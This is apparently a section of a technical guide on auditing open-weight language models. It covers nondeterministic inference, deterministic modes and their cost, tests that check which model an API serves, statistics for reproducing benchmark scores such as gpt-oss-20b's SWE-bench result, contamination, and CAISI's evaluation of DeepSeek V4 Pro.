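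Large models add two complications. The first is that several GPUs share the work, each computing part of a sum before the engine combines the parts, so moving from two GPUs to four regroups the additions. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) points out that one common way of combining the parts also depends on the batch size. The second is expert routing. Kimi K3 scores its experts for each token and uses the top 16. If the sixteenth and seventeenth scores are nearly equal, a rounding difference can swap them, and the token then passes through different weights. *IsoMoE* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored outputs, becomes especially unstable with such routing.

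Most rounding differences don't change the text, because one token is clearly the most likely. But sometimes two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Each run chose its top token, and the answers differed from that point on.

Thinking Machines Lab sent a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

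Differences in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size can change benchmark scores a lot when the answers are long. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models in 12 set-ups that differed only in these three things. With BF16 and a temperature of 0, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. On a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. With FP32, it was zero on the AIME and 0.12 points on the larger benchmark. A single run on a small benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a reproduction has failed. Yuan and colleagues recommend repeated runs at a normal temperature, reported with the mean and error bars, or FP32 if only one run is possible.

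### Deterministic modes and their cost

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab addressed this by making the kernels batch-invariant, so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. Only the operations that compute sums need changing: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step that relates each token to earlier ones). An attention kernel normally divides the earlier text into as many pieces as will keep the GPU busy. The batch-invariant version uses pieces of a fixed size, so it always divides 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

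Deterministic inference is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds in normal mode and 42 seconds in deterministic mode, down from 55 before the lab improved the attention kernel. SGLang's developers then built a faster version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, with most results between 25% and 45%. In one of its tests, 50 trials produced 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode.

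Gond and colleagues measured a larger loss on a server handling 11 requests at once. When one request required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and total speed fell from 931 tokens per second to 415. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates text at full speed, then recomputes it in blocks of fixed size and returns to the last matching token if the two results differ. More than half of the requests need no correction. *CoRun* (2026) controls the size of each batch instead of rewriting the kernels, and reports 15% to 324% higher throughput than batch-invariant inference.

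Even with batch invariance, two kinds of GPU can produce different outputs because each may round intermediate results differently. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) gets identical bits across GPU types by restricting the kernels to one standard arithmetic operation. Until engines adopt something similar, an auditor who wants to reproduce another team's exact text needs the same GPU model and software versions.

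Engine support for deterministic inference has improved. When SGLang's deterministic mode launched in 2025, it didn't cover mixture-of-experts models, or models that spread each sum over more than two GPUs. As of late November 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a mode that runs on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware and combines results from several GPUs in a fixed order. vLLM's developers still label it beta, and they have tested it on gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3, but their list of tested models doesn't include Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro.

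Deterministic output is very useful for finding bugs, since any change in the text must come from something the auditor changed. It also lets a second team confirm a specific harmful answer word for word. It is much less useful for estimating a score. A deterministic run gives the same score every time, but that score is only one of the range that slightly different set-ups would produce. If the server uses the wrong chat template, each run will also repeat the same wrong answers.

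### Own server or API

The main reason to run the model oneself is to control the weights, the settings and any filters around it. CAISI warns that tests through an API may give different results, especially on security and safeguards, so its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 apply only to the weights.

An auditor can get a model running but still run it incorrectly, so the auditor should publish the set-up. Artificial Analysis does this well, listing the GPUs, engine version, number formats and main launch options for each reference model. Its entry for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also includes the commit hash of the weights, but its entry for Kimi K3 doesn't, so readers can't be certain which version of the Kimi K3 files the firm loaded.

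Auditors who use an API don't need their own hardware. That may be reason enough to use one for a model like Kimi K3, since its developer's reference copy runs on eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs. A host's API is also the right thing to test when an audit is about what that host's customers actually get. The developer's own API is useful even to auditors who can run the model on their own server. If the two give different scores on the same prompts, the first thing to check is the auditor's configuration.

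API requests also sometimes fail. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis recorded errors, rate limits or timeouts on 31.6% of gpt-oss-120b requests to DeepInfra, 11.9% of those to CoreWeave, and none of those to several other hosts. A harness that counts failed requests as wrong answers would make DeepInfra and CoreWeave look far less accurate than they are.

### Testing which model an API serves

A host can save money by quietly serving a cheaper model than the one it names. Benchmark scores are a weak defence against this, particularly if the host swaps the model on only some requests. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text itself. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the weights, about ten times each, and measures how similar the answers are by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. The test then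 computes

distance = similarity within the trusted sample + similarity within the API sample − 2 × similarity between the samples,

where each term is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. If both samples come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To find out how large it gets by chance, the auditor repeats the calculation many times on pairs of samples that both come from the trusted copy.

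In simulations, the test detected altered models, such as quantised or watermarked ones, with a median success rate of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 API offerings of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Some differed from them more than an entirely different model would.

A difference doesn't prove cheating, however. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large distances between copies of the same model even at a reputable host, apparently because of different inference software. It also found that the test usually missed quantised versions of smaller models, which is hard to reconcile with the simulations of Gao and colleagues.

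*API-TAIL* is designed to allow for honest variation. It scores how surprising each answer would be coming from the named model, adjusts the temperature in the calculation until the batch as a whole looks normal, and counts the answers that still stand out. Across 26 honest API offerings of two models, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. With 200 requests, costing under $0.16, its detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of 16 cases where a host swapped the model on 10% of requests. Two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, caught no swaps in the settings where the team compared them. The method did badly when the substitute was the previous release of the same model at the same size. In one such case it missed the 10% swap every time and caught a 25% swap only 7% of the time.

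Other researchers look for signals that depend less on a host's text settings. *AgentProv* (2026) identifies a model by which tools it calls in set situations. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses one-token answers, since different models favour different numbers when asked for a random one.

*API-TAIL* requires auditors to have the named model's weights on their own machine, so it is of little use to those who use an API because they lack the hardware. The test by Gao and colleagues is more flexible, because the trusted sample can be the API's own earlier answers. An auditor with no server can save a few hundred responses on the first day of the audit and repeat the prompts on the last day to check whether the host changed the model in between.

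## Rerunning a published benchmark score

Once a model runs correctly, an auditor can check the scores its developer published. The auditor records the developer's exact claim, works out how the developer measured the score, decides how close the new score must be to count as a match, and only then runs the test. An auditor who decides what counts as a match after seeing the result can nearly always reach the preferred answer.

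### Writing down the claim

A headline such as "gpt-oss-20b scores 60.7% on SWE-bench Verified" leaves out most of what a second team needs to rerun it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 60.7% for the high reasoning setting, 53.2% for medium and 37.4% for low. The 60.7% is a pass@1 score, meaning the chance of solving a task in a single attempt. OpenAI ran only 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, a fixed subset that it had validated on its own infrastructure.

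A model's score can depend heavily on the number of attempts. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran the open-weight coding model Devstral-2 ten times on the benchmark. It solved 63.5% of tasks in one attempt on average, 76.2% at least once in five attempts, and 49.1% in all five.

Simple arithmetic can reveal undisclosed details of a benchmark run. OpenAI probably averaged its 60.7% score over several attempts per task, because one attempt at each of the 477 tasks could give 60.6% (289 successes) or 60.8% (290), but not 60.7%. Its card reports four attempts for two other models, o3 and o4-mini, and four could also produce this score.

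The auditor also needs the prompt, the harness, the scaffold and its tools, the sampling settings, the length limits and the scoring rule. The auditor needs version numbers too, because defaults change between versions. *DFT-Agent Bench* (2026), a test of agents that run physics simulations, has two versions of its agent software. By default, one allows 100 turns and 16,384 output tokens, and the other 60 turns and 8,192 tokens.

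Some published scores come with nearly everything needed to rerun them. OpenAI published its own harness for AIME without tools, and *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (Kundel, 2025) specifies 16 attempts per AIME question and 8 per GPQA question. NVIDIA's *inference with gpt oss 120b using stateful python code execution* (2025) uses similar settings: a temperature and top-p of 1.0, high reasoning effort, 16 attempts per question and output limited only by the context length. OpenAI's scores with tools are much harder to rerun.

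### Recovering the tools of gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI's card describes the coding tool only as a terminal "similar to the Codex CLI", the company's coding agent, so Mavrin had to infer the tools from the model's calls.

From logs of earlier agent runs, Mavrin extracted passages in which the model reasoned about its next action, then gave 651 of them back to the model with no tools defined. The model tried to run a shell command in 4.8% of cases, list a directory in 3.4%, and apply a patch to a file in 1.2%. Mavrin then used more targeted prompts to find out which arguments each tool takes.

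Asking the model to list its tools worked less well. Across 160 answers it named more than 170 tools, most of them rarely, so Mavrin compared the names with the calls the model had made. The model mentioned "delete_file" in 8.8% of answers and "write_file" in 7.5% but never called either, and Mavrin dismissed both as inventions. It had called the directory listing 101 times, a search tool 11 times and a file reader 3 times. That was thin evidence for the file reader, but once Mavrin defined it, the model used it on 21.2% of prompts about reading code, up from 1.2%.

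Two details of the set-up also mattered. OpenAI's documentation puts tool definitions in the "developer" message, but the model called the tools reliably only after Mavrin moved them to the system message. Most servers convert harmony, the conversation format OpenAI used in training, to and from a more common one. Mavrin suspected that this conversion distorted the model's output, so Mavrin's scaffold skips it.

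| Test | OpenAI's score | Mavrin's score | Mavrin's 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, high effort | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2% to 64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium effort | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3% to 57.7% |
| AIME 2025 with tools, medium effort | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5% to 95.0% |

The AIME result is good evidence that the tools work, since the model scores only 72.1% at medium effort without them. The medium-effort coding result is cleaner than the high-effort one, for which Mavrin retried runs that ran out of context. Three matches are also more convincing than one, because a scaffold tuned to hit a single score would probably miss the others.

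Mavrin changed the tools and the message format together and reports no test of either alone, so nobody knows how much each contributed. The matching scores also don't prove that OpenAI used these tools, since a different set could produce the same scores.

The task counts in Mavrin's results need checking too. A score of 60.4% is 302 tasks out of 500. But 53.3% is impossible with one attempt at each of 500 tasks, because 266 successes give 53.2% and 267 give 53.4%. A count of 266 out of 499 would give 53.3%, so one task may be missing. On AIME's 30 questions, 91.7% would mean 27.5 correct answers, so Mavrin must have run the test more than once. Eight attempts per question would fit, since 220 correct answers out of 240 is 91.7%.

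### How much a close match proves

The usual measure of a score's uncertainty is its standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for questions that a model gets either right or wrong:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. For 60.4% on 500 tasks, this is 2.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, or about 4.3 points, which is roughly what Mavrin reports.

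The difference between two independent scores is more uncertain than either score:

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

If OpenAI's score on 477 tasks comes from one attempt per task, it also has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 3.1 points. Mavrin scored 0.3 points lower than OpenAI, with a 95% interval from 6.4 points lower to 5.8 points higher. The close match is therefore compatible with a true gap of up to about six points in either direction.

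The two teams also used slightly different sets of tasks. Mavrin ran all 500 and solved 302, while OpenAI left out 23. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many of those 23 Mavrin solved. If Mavrin's run solved all of them, its score on OpenAI's 477 tasks would be 58.5%, and if it solved none, 63.3%. Anyone with the list of 477 tasks could find the exact score in minutes by rescoring Mavrin's run.

AIME has 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points. Mavrin's interval for AIME is about as narrow as one would expect from 240 independent attempts, but the eight attempts at each question aren't independent. If a question is too hard for the model, most or all of them will fail. The interval is therefore probably too narrow as an estimate of the model's general mathematical ability. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, deals with this by resampling whole questions instead of single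 attempts.

Treating related questions as independent can understate the standard error of a benchmark score. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller found that its correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if every question were independent.

### What repeated runs can reduce

A score is uncertain for two reasons. The model may answer the same question differently next time, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls prediction noise. And another equally good set of questions might have been easier or harder for the model, which Wang calls data noise. If the model attempts each of n questions K times,

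variance of the score = (data variance + prediction variance / K) / n.

Repeated runs reduce only the prediction noise. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Going from one attempt per question to two cuts the total variance by a third, and going to four cuts it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest is data noise, which only more questions can reduce.

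Data noise matters when the claim is about a general skill, such as programming, but much less when the auditor only wants to check whether the same model gets the same score on the same tasks, because the mix of easy and hard tasks is then identical for both teams. The six-point margin calculated above includes data noise, so it is wider than necessary for a strict reproduction.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured prediction noise by running each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 60,000 attempts in all. Within a combination, the best and worst runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation was typically about 1.5 points. If Mavrin's and OpenAI's runs vary by that much, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.1 points, so the match between their scores is consistent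 with a true gap of up to about four points. With ten runs on each side, that margin would shrink to 1.3 points.

Lowering the temperature to 0 is a poor substitute for repeated runs. In the same experiments, it didn't reduce the variation, and it lowered one model's score from 31.4% to 20.4%. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same 93 tokens, then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. Only the run that searched the directory fixed the bug. Miller also advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour the auditor is trying to measure.

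Paired comparison is more useful. The auditor subtracts one score from the other on each question, then calculates the standard error of those differences. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so much of the data noise cancels. Wang gives the example of models that score around 50% on HumanEval, a coding test of 164 questions. Without pairing, two models' scores must differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4.

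Wang also found that, with one attempt per question, the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single score. Pairing would therefore reduce the standard error in Mavrin's comparison from 3.1 points to about 2.2. But it requires OpenAI's result on each task, which a published total doesn't contain. Scores are much easier to check when developers publish task-level results.

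### Choosing the rule in advance

Many studies count a rerun as successful if the new score falls inside the old score's 95% interval. A noisier original score is easier to reproduce under this rule because its interval is wider. *GeoNatureAgent (GNA)* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with maps and environmental data, reran Gemini 2.5 Pro and got 41.9%, compared with an earlier average of 48.0% and an interval from 39.8% to 56.3%. The study concludes that its harness is reproducible, but a real drop of six points would also have passed this test.

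A better rule is an equivalence test. Before the run, the auditor chooses the largest gap that wouldn't matter, say 3 points. The score counts as reproduced only if the whole interval for the difference lies within 3 points of zero, and as not reproduced only if the whole interval lies beyond that. Anything else is inconclusive. Mavrin's paper sets no such rule. Under this one, its high-effort coding score would be inconclusive even with the narrower four-point margin of error, because the two scores are nearly identical but haven't been measured precisely enough.

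*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its equivalence bounds in advance. It also includes a null test that compares two samples from the same model, so any difference it finds must be a false alarm. An auditor can do the same by running one set-up twice.

The number of runs depends on the gap that the auditor wants to detect. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of catching a real difference, each side needs roughly

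runs = 16 × (standard deviation between runs / gap)².

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that if scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a five-point gap takes 2 runs per side, a two-point gap takes 9, and a one-point gap takes 36. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the variation they measured does not apply everywhere, so an auditor should measure it with a few trial runs before deciding how many runs to do.

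### Reported gains that shrank on retesting

In early 2025, many research groups reported that reinforcement learning had made small models better at mathematics. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) retested these models under uniform conditions. The original papers had used at least six evaluation harnesses, temperatures from 0 to 0.7, and from 1 to 64 attempts per question.

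They first measured how much a score can vary when the model stays the same. They ran nine models, six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion, with 20 random seeds each. (A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices.) The tests were the 2024 AIME (30 questions), the 2023 AMC (40 questions), and MATH500 (500 questions).

Hochlehnert and colleagues report that scores on the small tests had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The upper figure can't be a standard deviation, because 30 independent questions can't produce one above 9.1 points. It is probably the gap between the best and worst runs. In their later results for the 2024 AIME, the largest standard deviation is 8.9 points. With this much variation, one run on 30 questions is weak evidence of a gain of a few points, and they recommend at least ten seeds on tests this small.

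Other settings moved the scores too:

- **Sampling.** Changing the temperature shifted accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing top-p shifted it by up to 8.
- **Hardware.** On the 2024 AIME, one model's average differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, and another's by up to 6. With ten seeds per cluster, chance alone would often produce a spread of about 4 points, so hardware probably accounts for only part of this.
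- **Harness.** Two harnesses gave one model the same score, 26.6%, but gave another 22.2% and 17.7%.
- **Prompt format.** Models trained to follow instructions did best with their own chat template and a prompt written for mathematics. They consistently did worse with no template.
- **Output length.** Low limits reduced accuracy, as they did at some hosts of GLM-5.2.

The team then retested more than 30 models, using ten seeds for the AIME and AMC and three for the larger tests. This table shows several made by applying further reinforcement learning to the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds.

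| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 86.6 ± 0.6 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

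The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but these almost disappeared when the tests were rerun. Hochlehnert and colleagues judge that only DeepScaleR improved robustly. II-Thought and FastCuRL improved on the 2024 AIME, but their gains were smaller on the 2025 test, which the team takes as a sign of overfitting to the older one.

Their finding that STILL-3 shows no significant improvement is too harsh, at least for the 2024 questions. An average over ten runs is much more precise than a single run, and STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points has a standard error of about 2.3, so seed noise alone is unlikely to explain it. Data noise still could, since the test has only 30 questions and the gain on the 2025 questions is just 1.7 points.

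Reinforcement learning did better when it started from a base model, which has had no instruction training. Oat-Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter base model from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500, but the original developer's instruction-trained version scored 82.9%. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked solutions gave the most dependable gains. OpenThinker, which was trained this way, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for its starting model.

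These are small models with training recipes from early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in the much larger models that came later. The findings about measurement have held up better. *GeoNatureAgent* found that a new version of the system prompt raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 25.8% to 48.4%, though with only one run per prompt. Bjarnason and colleagues' results suggest that noise between runs is smaller on a 500-task benchmark but can still produce an apparent gain of two or three points.

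Wang cautions that varying the seed reveals only prediction noise. A model could give identical answers on every seed and still score well only because of a lucky set of questions, which is data noise. In Wang's paired comparisons, however, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise, so extra runs are often worthwhile.

### When a rerun falls short

Mistakes in the set-up are common and can lower a rerun's score far more than chance can, though a low score may also mean that the developer exaggerated. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 scored 63.5% in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other. A developer who ran a test ten times and published just the best result would gain only about 2.3 points on average, assuming the typical standard deviation of 1.5. A gap of 20 or 30 points is therefore a reason to check the set-up closely before accusing the developer.

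In *AIME 25 Accuracy Discrepancy for GPT-OSS-20B (Reasoning Effort=High)*, the user jiayi37u got 85.8% without tools, while OpenAI had published 91.7%. Another user in the discussion found that the model's answers averaged 782 tokens, while OpenAI's averaged about 20,000. A third user got about 90% after setting the output limit to 65,536 tokens.

*Test GPT-OSS-120B on livecodebench* describes a worse failure on a programming test. A user got 69% at medium effort but only 61% at high effort, where the published score is 87.8%. Both gpt-oss models score better at high effort than at medium on every coding test in OpenAI's model card, so the reversal strongly suggests a fault. The user had set the temperature to 0.6 instead of the recommended 1.0, but that may not explain the whole gap.

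| What the auditor sees | Likely fault | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High effort scores below medium | Answers cut off, or wrong sampling settings | Share of answers that hit the length limit |
| Answers far shorter than the developer's | The effort setting isn't reaching the model | The exact text that the model receives |
| Repeated calls to tools that don't exist | The scaffold lacks tools the model trained with | Tool names in the logs |
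| High partial credit but few full passes | The scorer rejects the answer's format | A sample of failed answers, read by hand |
| Many empty answers | Server errors that the harness counts as wrong | The error log |

*GeoNatureAgent* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 30.1% of tasks but earned 85% partial credit. The paper suggests that a mismatch between the model's tool calls and the format the scorer expected may explain the gap.

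A short functional test before a full rerun can catch the more obvious faults. OpenAI's own test for gpt-oss sends a series of requests that require tool calls. According to Kundel, a correct set-up should produce no invalid requests and succeed more than 90% of the time.

An auditor who has rewritten the harness also needs to test the new version. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) runs the same agent and model through a benchmark's original harness and through the rewritten one, usually three times each. On MLGym-Bench, both gave 80.6%. On a finance benchmark, they gave 90.1% and 85.2%, but the runs varied so much that the difference could easily be chance.

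The auditor can then run a second model whose published score other teams have already reproduced. If that model matches its published score and the audited one doesn't, the general set-up is probably sound, though the audited model may still need a special tool or format. Reading the audited model's failed attempts helps check for this. If the model received the right prompt, had working tools and enough room to finish, and still got the answers wrong, the published score becomes harder to believe. The auditor should then ask the developer for its transcripts, since comparing both transcripts of the same task often shows how the runs differed.

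Fixing faults can introduce bias, because an auditor who stops adjusting the set-up as soon as the score matches may have stopped on a lucky run. It is safer to debug on a separate group of tasks, freeze the set-up, and then run the full test the planned number of times.

### When the tested model is not the released one

Sometimes no set-up can reproduce a score because the developer tested different weights from the ones it released. In April 2025, Meta announced its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick with a high score on LMArena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In the announcement, Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version" that it had not released, and the released model ranked far lower. LMArena later said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version had been customised to appeal to voters.

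OpenAI was more open about a similar difference between the tested and released versions of gpt-oss. To estimate what a malicious user could do, it fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for dangerous biology and cybersecurity tasks, tested those versions, and said it would not release them. Outsiders would have to repeat the fine-tuning to check those scores. One of the model card's cybersecurity results is for a "launch candidate" of gpt-oss-120b, which may differ from the final model.

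A developer can remove this doubt by publishing the hash of the tested weights next to each score. If there is no hash, the auditor should ask the developer whether the tested and released files are identical, and put the answer in the audit report.

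## Testing the model on tasks its developer did not choose

An auditor can reproduce a score exactly and still learn little about how the model will do on new tasks. The test questions may have been in the model's training data. Its developer may have trained it for that style of test, or published only its best results. Rerunning the same tests would then reproduce a misleading score, so the auditor also needs tasks that the developer didn't choose and preferably couldn't have seen.

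### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means that benchmark questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four ways this happens. Web crawlers collect the benchmark's own files. They also collect blog posts and worked solutions that repeat the questions. Datasets for instruction training include similar questions and answers. Some developers deliberately add test questions to rank higher on a leaderboard. Reworded and translated copies also help a model score higher, and a search for exact matches misses them.

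Anyone with the training data can search it for benchmark questions. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a small model meant for robots, looked for five-word sequences that the training documents shared with benchmark questions, and gave rarer sequences more weight. It then used a second model to find fine-tuning examples close in meaning to a benchmark question, and counted an example only if it also asked for the same thing. An auditor could repeat this search on a fully open model such as Apertus, but not on Kimi K3.

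An auditor without the training data has to infer contamination from the model's behaviour, for example by checking whether the model assigns suspiciously high probabilities to the tokens in a test. This signal is often weak. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites systematic evaluations in which it was hard to tell which texts a modern model had been trained on.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found that one method could detect exposure even to a dataset as small as a benchmark, provided it was also given similar questions that the model had definitely not seen. Few benchmarks come with such a comparison set. None of the methods in the study could reliably identify which part of a benchmark the developer had trained on, and their signals were less stable on models from industry.

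Contamination is even harder to detect in reasoning models. Developers train these models on questions, long stretches of reasoning and answers, but don't release the reasoning. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that a detector therefore lacks much of the text the model may have memorised.

When a contamination detector finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that a score is uncontaminated. Testing the model on new questions of the same type is usually more informative. Hochlehnert and colleagues, for example, found smaller gains on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one. Giving the new questions to other models as well helps the auditor interpret a lower score. If every model's score drops by ten points, the new test is probably just harder, but contamination or tuning is more likely if only the audited model's score drops.

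### Tuning to a benchmark and selective reporting

A developer can raise a score without training on any test questions, by training on thousands of similar tasks or by releasing whichever version scores best. The score then overstates how good the model is at programming in general. The extra training can still help users, since a model trained for a certain kind of bug fix will be better at it.

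An auditor can check whether a model was tuned to a public test by comparing its score with its score on a private test of the same skill. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because developers of open-weight models tune them more to public benchmarks.

Selective reporting is easier to spot, because the auditor can list the skills that the developer's tests leave out. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) did this for Kimi K3. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cybersecurity or recall from long documents. When Epoch AI ran its hard mathematics test, FrontierMath, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro,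 which was seven months old.

Auditors can be selective too, even without meaning to. The remedy is to fix the list of tests before seeing any results.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on nine benchmarks in five domains. CAISI had committed to this set of benchmarks beforehand, and it published the results on May 1.

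| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
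| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (held out) | 46% | no score | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |

CAISI wrote PortBench itself and has not published the tasks. The model has to rewrite a working command-line program in a different programming language. Its score is the percentage of hidden test cases that the new program passes. ARC-AGI-2, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of puzzles in which the model works out a rule from a few examples. "Semi-private" means that a limited number of third parties may have seen the tasks.

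All the models used the same simple scaffold on the agent tests, with a budget of 1 million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and the cybersecurity test and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. In its later report on GLM-5.2, CAISI defines weighted tokens as

weighted tokens = output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens.

The last term accounts for an agent rereading its history. With a history of 200,000 tokens, every step adds 4,000 weighted tokens before the agent writes anything.

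DeepSeek's own results are more favorable to V4 Pro than CAISI's. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on 8 of the 21 tests for which both have scores, and loses several others by a fraction of a point. CAISI concludes that on these tests V4 Pro is about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's own suite, V4 Pro performed most like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

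Almost all of the difference comes from three tests that DeepSeek didn't report (PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the cybersecurity test). On science and mathematics, V4 Pro matched or slightly outperformed Opus 4.6. The cybersecurity score is less certain than the others because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the tasks and estimated the full score.

PortBench, the private software test, seems to be harder than the public one and to separate strong models from weaker ones more sharply. V4 Pro dropped from 74% on the public test to 44% on PortBench, but GPT-5.4 mini, a closed American model, dropped from 73% to 41%, so V4 Pro's drop alone is weak evidence of contamination. V4 Pro also lags on the cybersecurity test, and secrecy can't explain that gap because CAISI describes the benchmark as public. The results fit a model that is relatively weak at long agent tasks and unfamiliar puzzles at least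 as well as they fit one that memorised its tests.

They also don't show that DeepSeek hid bad results. It couldn't have run PortBench, and it published results in which V4 Pro came last of six models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, when the models could use tools.

### How CAISI gets from scores to months

To combine the tests, CAISI uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that model i solves task j is

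p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty, so if one model's ability exceeds another's, its odds are higher by the same factor on every task. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and gives each of the five domains equal weight.

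It then stretches the scale so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten:

odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400).

GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and V4 Pro has 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then about 14 to 1, so it should solve the task about 93% of the time.

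| Model | Points | Odds compared with V4 Pro | Chance on a task V4 Pro solves half the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | 14 times | 93% |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 | 3.1 times | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | same | 50% |
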